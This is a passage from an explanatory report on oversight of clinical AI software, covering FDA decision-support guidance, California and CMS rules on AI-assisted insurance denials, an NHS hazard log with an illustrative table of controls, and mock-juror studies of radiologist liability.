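The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how software can pass the test of independent review. Developers should state in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing data such as the bus driver's recent weight.

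The FDA argues in the guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when clinicians lack time to consider other information. It therefore regulates software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. Device rules apply to software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, for example, while software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

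A clinician can be short of time even when a case isn't medically urgent. The bus driver's five-week cough was not an emergency, but the GP had a full waiting room. Physicians in Everett's trial took 60 to 90 seconds longer per written case when they answered before seeing the model's analysis. If reviewing the basis of a score adds about as much time, a GP with 30 such patients a day would need another 30 to 45 minutes.

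The main change in 2026 is that the FDA says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Previously, unregulated software could provide only a list of treatment recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

However, the software itself may be wrong about how many options are appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A tool that wrongly rated lung cancer as improbable would have shown the bus driver's GP only "viral infection", whereas a list might have included cancer. But lists aren't clearly safer, because in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions when it gave a list of diagnoses.

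The test also depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible. Under the guidance, developers may in some cases need to test usability, but they do not generally have to show that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, or that doing so helps them catch errors. The earlier experiments with explanations gave mixed results on whether it helps.

Makers of exempt software don't need FDA clearance and, unlike device makers, don't have to report injuries. If a GP misses a cancer because she trusted a score from exempt software, the FDA may never hear about it.

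### Who may refuse to pay for care

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. Insurers may use AI in their reviews, but the tool must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data.

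The law does not stop software from approving a request. Treating approvals differently from denials is sensible because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can leave a patient without care. The rule suggested earlier for diagnosis, that a model can add a test but never cancel one, is asymmetric in the same way.

SB 1120 requires a physician to consider the patient's circumstances but sets no minimum time for doing so. Cigna's alleged batch denials also came from doctors, so an auditor would need to see how long each decision took.

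California's law would probably not have helped Frances Walter or Gene Lokken even if they had lived there, because federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. Before a plan issues a denial on medical grounds, a physician or another appropriate professional must review it.

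In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance on predictions like those of nH Predict. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it can't end her care based on that prediction alone and must first reassess her condition. CMS proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI in late 2024, but left them out of the final rule it published in April 2025.

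A plan could satisfy these rules on paper by having a doctor reassess every patient and agree with the prediction every time. CMS could check for this by comparing the predicted and actual last days of payment. The ten patients in the earlier example had widely varying needs, so if a plan stopped paying on day 17 for nearly all patients like them, its reassessments would be a formality.

CMS has also planned a pilot of AI in traditional Medicare, called WISeR, which was due to start in six states in January 2026. Technology companies help review requests for certain services. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the savings, so the clinician could face the same pressure as naviHealth's reviewers.

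### A hazard log for the bus driver's software

In England, two NHS standards require organisations to plan for errors in health software. DCB0129 applies to companies that make the software, and DCB0160 to the NHS organisations that use it. Each company or organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each problem would be, and which controls reduce the risk. The officer also approves the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough to use. Both standards predate most of today's AI tools, and NHS England has been reviewing them.

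A weak entry for the bus driver's software would list "GP to use clinical judgement" as its only control. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, a manufacturer should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and use warnings and training last.

The table shows a better entry for the hazard "wrong low-risk result believed". The possible causes are an out-of-date record, a badly chosen threshold or an error by the model. The harm is a late diagnosis of lung cancer, which could kill the patient. The numbers are invented and show what happens to 100 patients with lung cancer whom the software would wrongly rate as low-risk without the first control.

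| Control | What it relies on | Patients it catches | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the last recorded weight is over a year old, the software withholds its rating and asks staff to weigh the patient | Software and practice staff | 20 | 80 |
| The system requests an X-ray for any smoker or ex-smoker over 40 with an unexplained cough, whatever the score, and the GP must give a reason to cancel it | Software default | 25 | 55 |
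| The GP notices a sign that contradicts the score and refers the patient | GP's vigilance | 11 | 44 |
| After three weeks, a text message asks whether the cough has gone and offers an X-ray | Patient | 14 | 30 |
| Each month, a nurse contacts low-rated patients who have come back with the same symptom | Practice routine | 5 | 25 |

In this example, the GP catches 20% of the patients who reach her without an X-ray request. If she were the only control, she would miss 80 patients. If training doubled her success rate, she would still miss 60, compared with the 25 missed when all five controls are in place.

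The other controls also have weaknesses. Jabbour's trial suggests that a clinician may take a withheld rating as reassurance, so the software should ask for the missing weight instead of leaving a blank. Automatic X-ray requests would send many healthy people for X-rays, which can also miss lung cancer. However, NICE already recommends an urgent chest X-ray for people over 40 who have ever smoked and have an unexplained cough, so the software would mostly enforce existing advice.

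A single fault can also defeat several controls. If the record wrongly listed the bus driver as having never smoked, the software would not request an X-ray, and the GP would have less reason to suspect cancer. If the record also had an old phone number, he would not get the text. A safety officer should therefore check whether the controls could fail for the same reason before she adds up their benefits.

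ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that their controls work. For the control "GP to use clinical judgement", this would mean giving GPs cases with planted errors and counting how many they catch. If GPs caught only 20%, a safety officer who had to record that figure would find it hard to accept clinical judgement as the only control.

### Should the clinician be the safeguard?

The World Health Organization holds that people should stay in control of medical decisions and that "the final decision should remain with humans" (quoted in Gitau, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, 2026). Medical associations tend to agree. The sponsor of California's SB 1120 said during debate on the bill that AI "should not be the final say" (California Medical Association, *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with*, 2024).

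There is a good case for this view. A clinician can examine the patient and gather facts that the model lacks, as Vyonne Njeri did when she listened to the baby's heart. A patient can ask the clinician to explain a decision and can argue with it. Without a rule requiring a doctor's involvement, an insurer could let an algorithm refuse care on its own.

In a 2024 JAMA article, *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter argue that hospitals can't depend on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe, because people are poor at staying alert for occasional errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

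Tom Lawton and colleagues say that clinicians may become "liability sinks", people who take on the legal responsibility for a system's failure. They argue that a doctor who approves an AI recommendation may have to answer for harm from a system that she didn't design and can't fully inspect.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) brings the two complaints together in one example. A doctor examines a thyroid lump with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, and she may be liable if the tool was right.

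That example is a false alarm. If the tool had wrongly called a cancer harmless, overriding it would have meant ordering a biopsy, which is much easier to defend in court. Fear of blame might therefore protect patients whose doctor suspects that an all-clear is wrong, but it does little for those whose doctor never suspects it.

The little evidence available doesn't support one possible defense of giving clinicians the final say, that they would check less if someone else were responsible for their mistakes. In Bernstein's X-ray experiment, radiologists who knew that the AI's result would stay on record caught no more of the cancers the AI had missed. But they faced no real patients or lawsuits, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accountability works in practice.

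The critics' best reply is that a clinician can have the authority to decide without being the main defence against the model's errors. In the hazard log, the GP can still cancel any X-ray, but four of the five controls don't depend on her spotting a mistake. This seems right and compatible with WHO's principle. The harder disagreement is over who should pay when every control fails. Unlike a GP, companies and hospitals can redesign software or hire staff to trace missed patients, and making them share the cost would give them a reason to do so.

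A new EU directive makes developers liable for defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, even if the injured person can't prove negligence. But patients may struggle to show that a model is defective if it misses one cancer in ten and its maker never claimed it would miss fewer.

### What mock jurors decide

Clinicians' fear of blame seems reasonable, at least in the US. In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to judge hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly gave participants one of five versions (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version did not mention AI, while in the others an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed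 it too. Some of these versions also gave the system's error rate.

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found what she missed. When the AI had found the brain bleed, 72.9% sided against her, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing an abnormality that AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants were more lenient if the AI had missed the abnormality too, and tended to be more lenient if they knew the AI's error rate.

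A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued would therefore do best to agree with the AI and act on whatever it flags. If it flags nothing, she has less reason to keep looking, because jurors are more forgiving of a miss that the AI also made. In the earlier formula, this pressure would raise c and lower s.

The effect on patients could be good or bad. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients. If the share of these patients that radiologists detect (c) rose from 95% to 98%, they would detect 27 more people per 1,000 ill patients. If the share they detect among patients the model misses (s) fell from 60% to 30%, they would detect 30 fewer. Radiologists would also dismiss fewer false alarms, so more healthy people would have tests.

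A follow-up experiment found that radiologists could reduce their liability by reading a scan twice. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she had read the scan once, compared with 53% if she had read it twice. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points, if the two groups were about the same size. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time but should lower the radiologist's legal risk.

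This could be a helpful incentive. A radiologist who makes and records her first reading before seeing the AI's output is following a commit-first design, which probably protects some patients as well. But the jurors rewarded the radiologist even though she missed the abnormality both times, so a hospital worried about lawsuits could ask for a hurried second look that helps its legal defense but not its patients.

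The percentages are poor predictions of real verdicts. Participants read a short summary, heard no expert witnesses and didn't have to reach a decision together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Neither experiment tested how jurors treat a radiologist who orders a needless test because of a false alarm. But clinicians act on what they expect a court to do, and these results give them some reason to follow the AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rate may weaken that incentive, but a hospital can give a reliable rate only if it has measured how often the model is wrong on its own patients.
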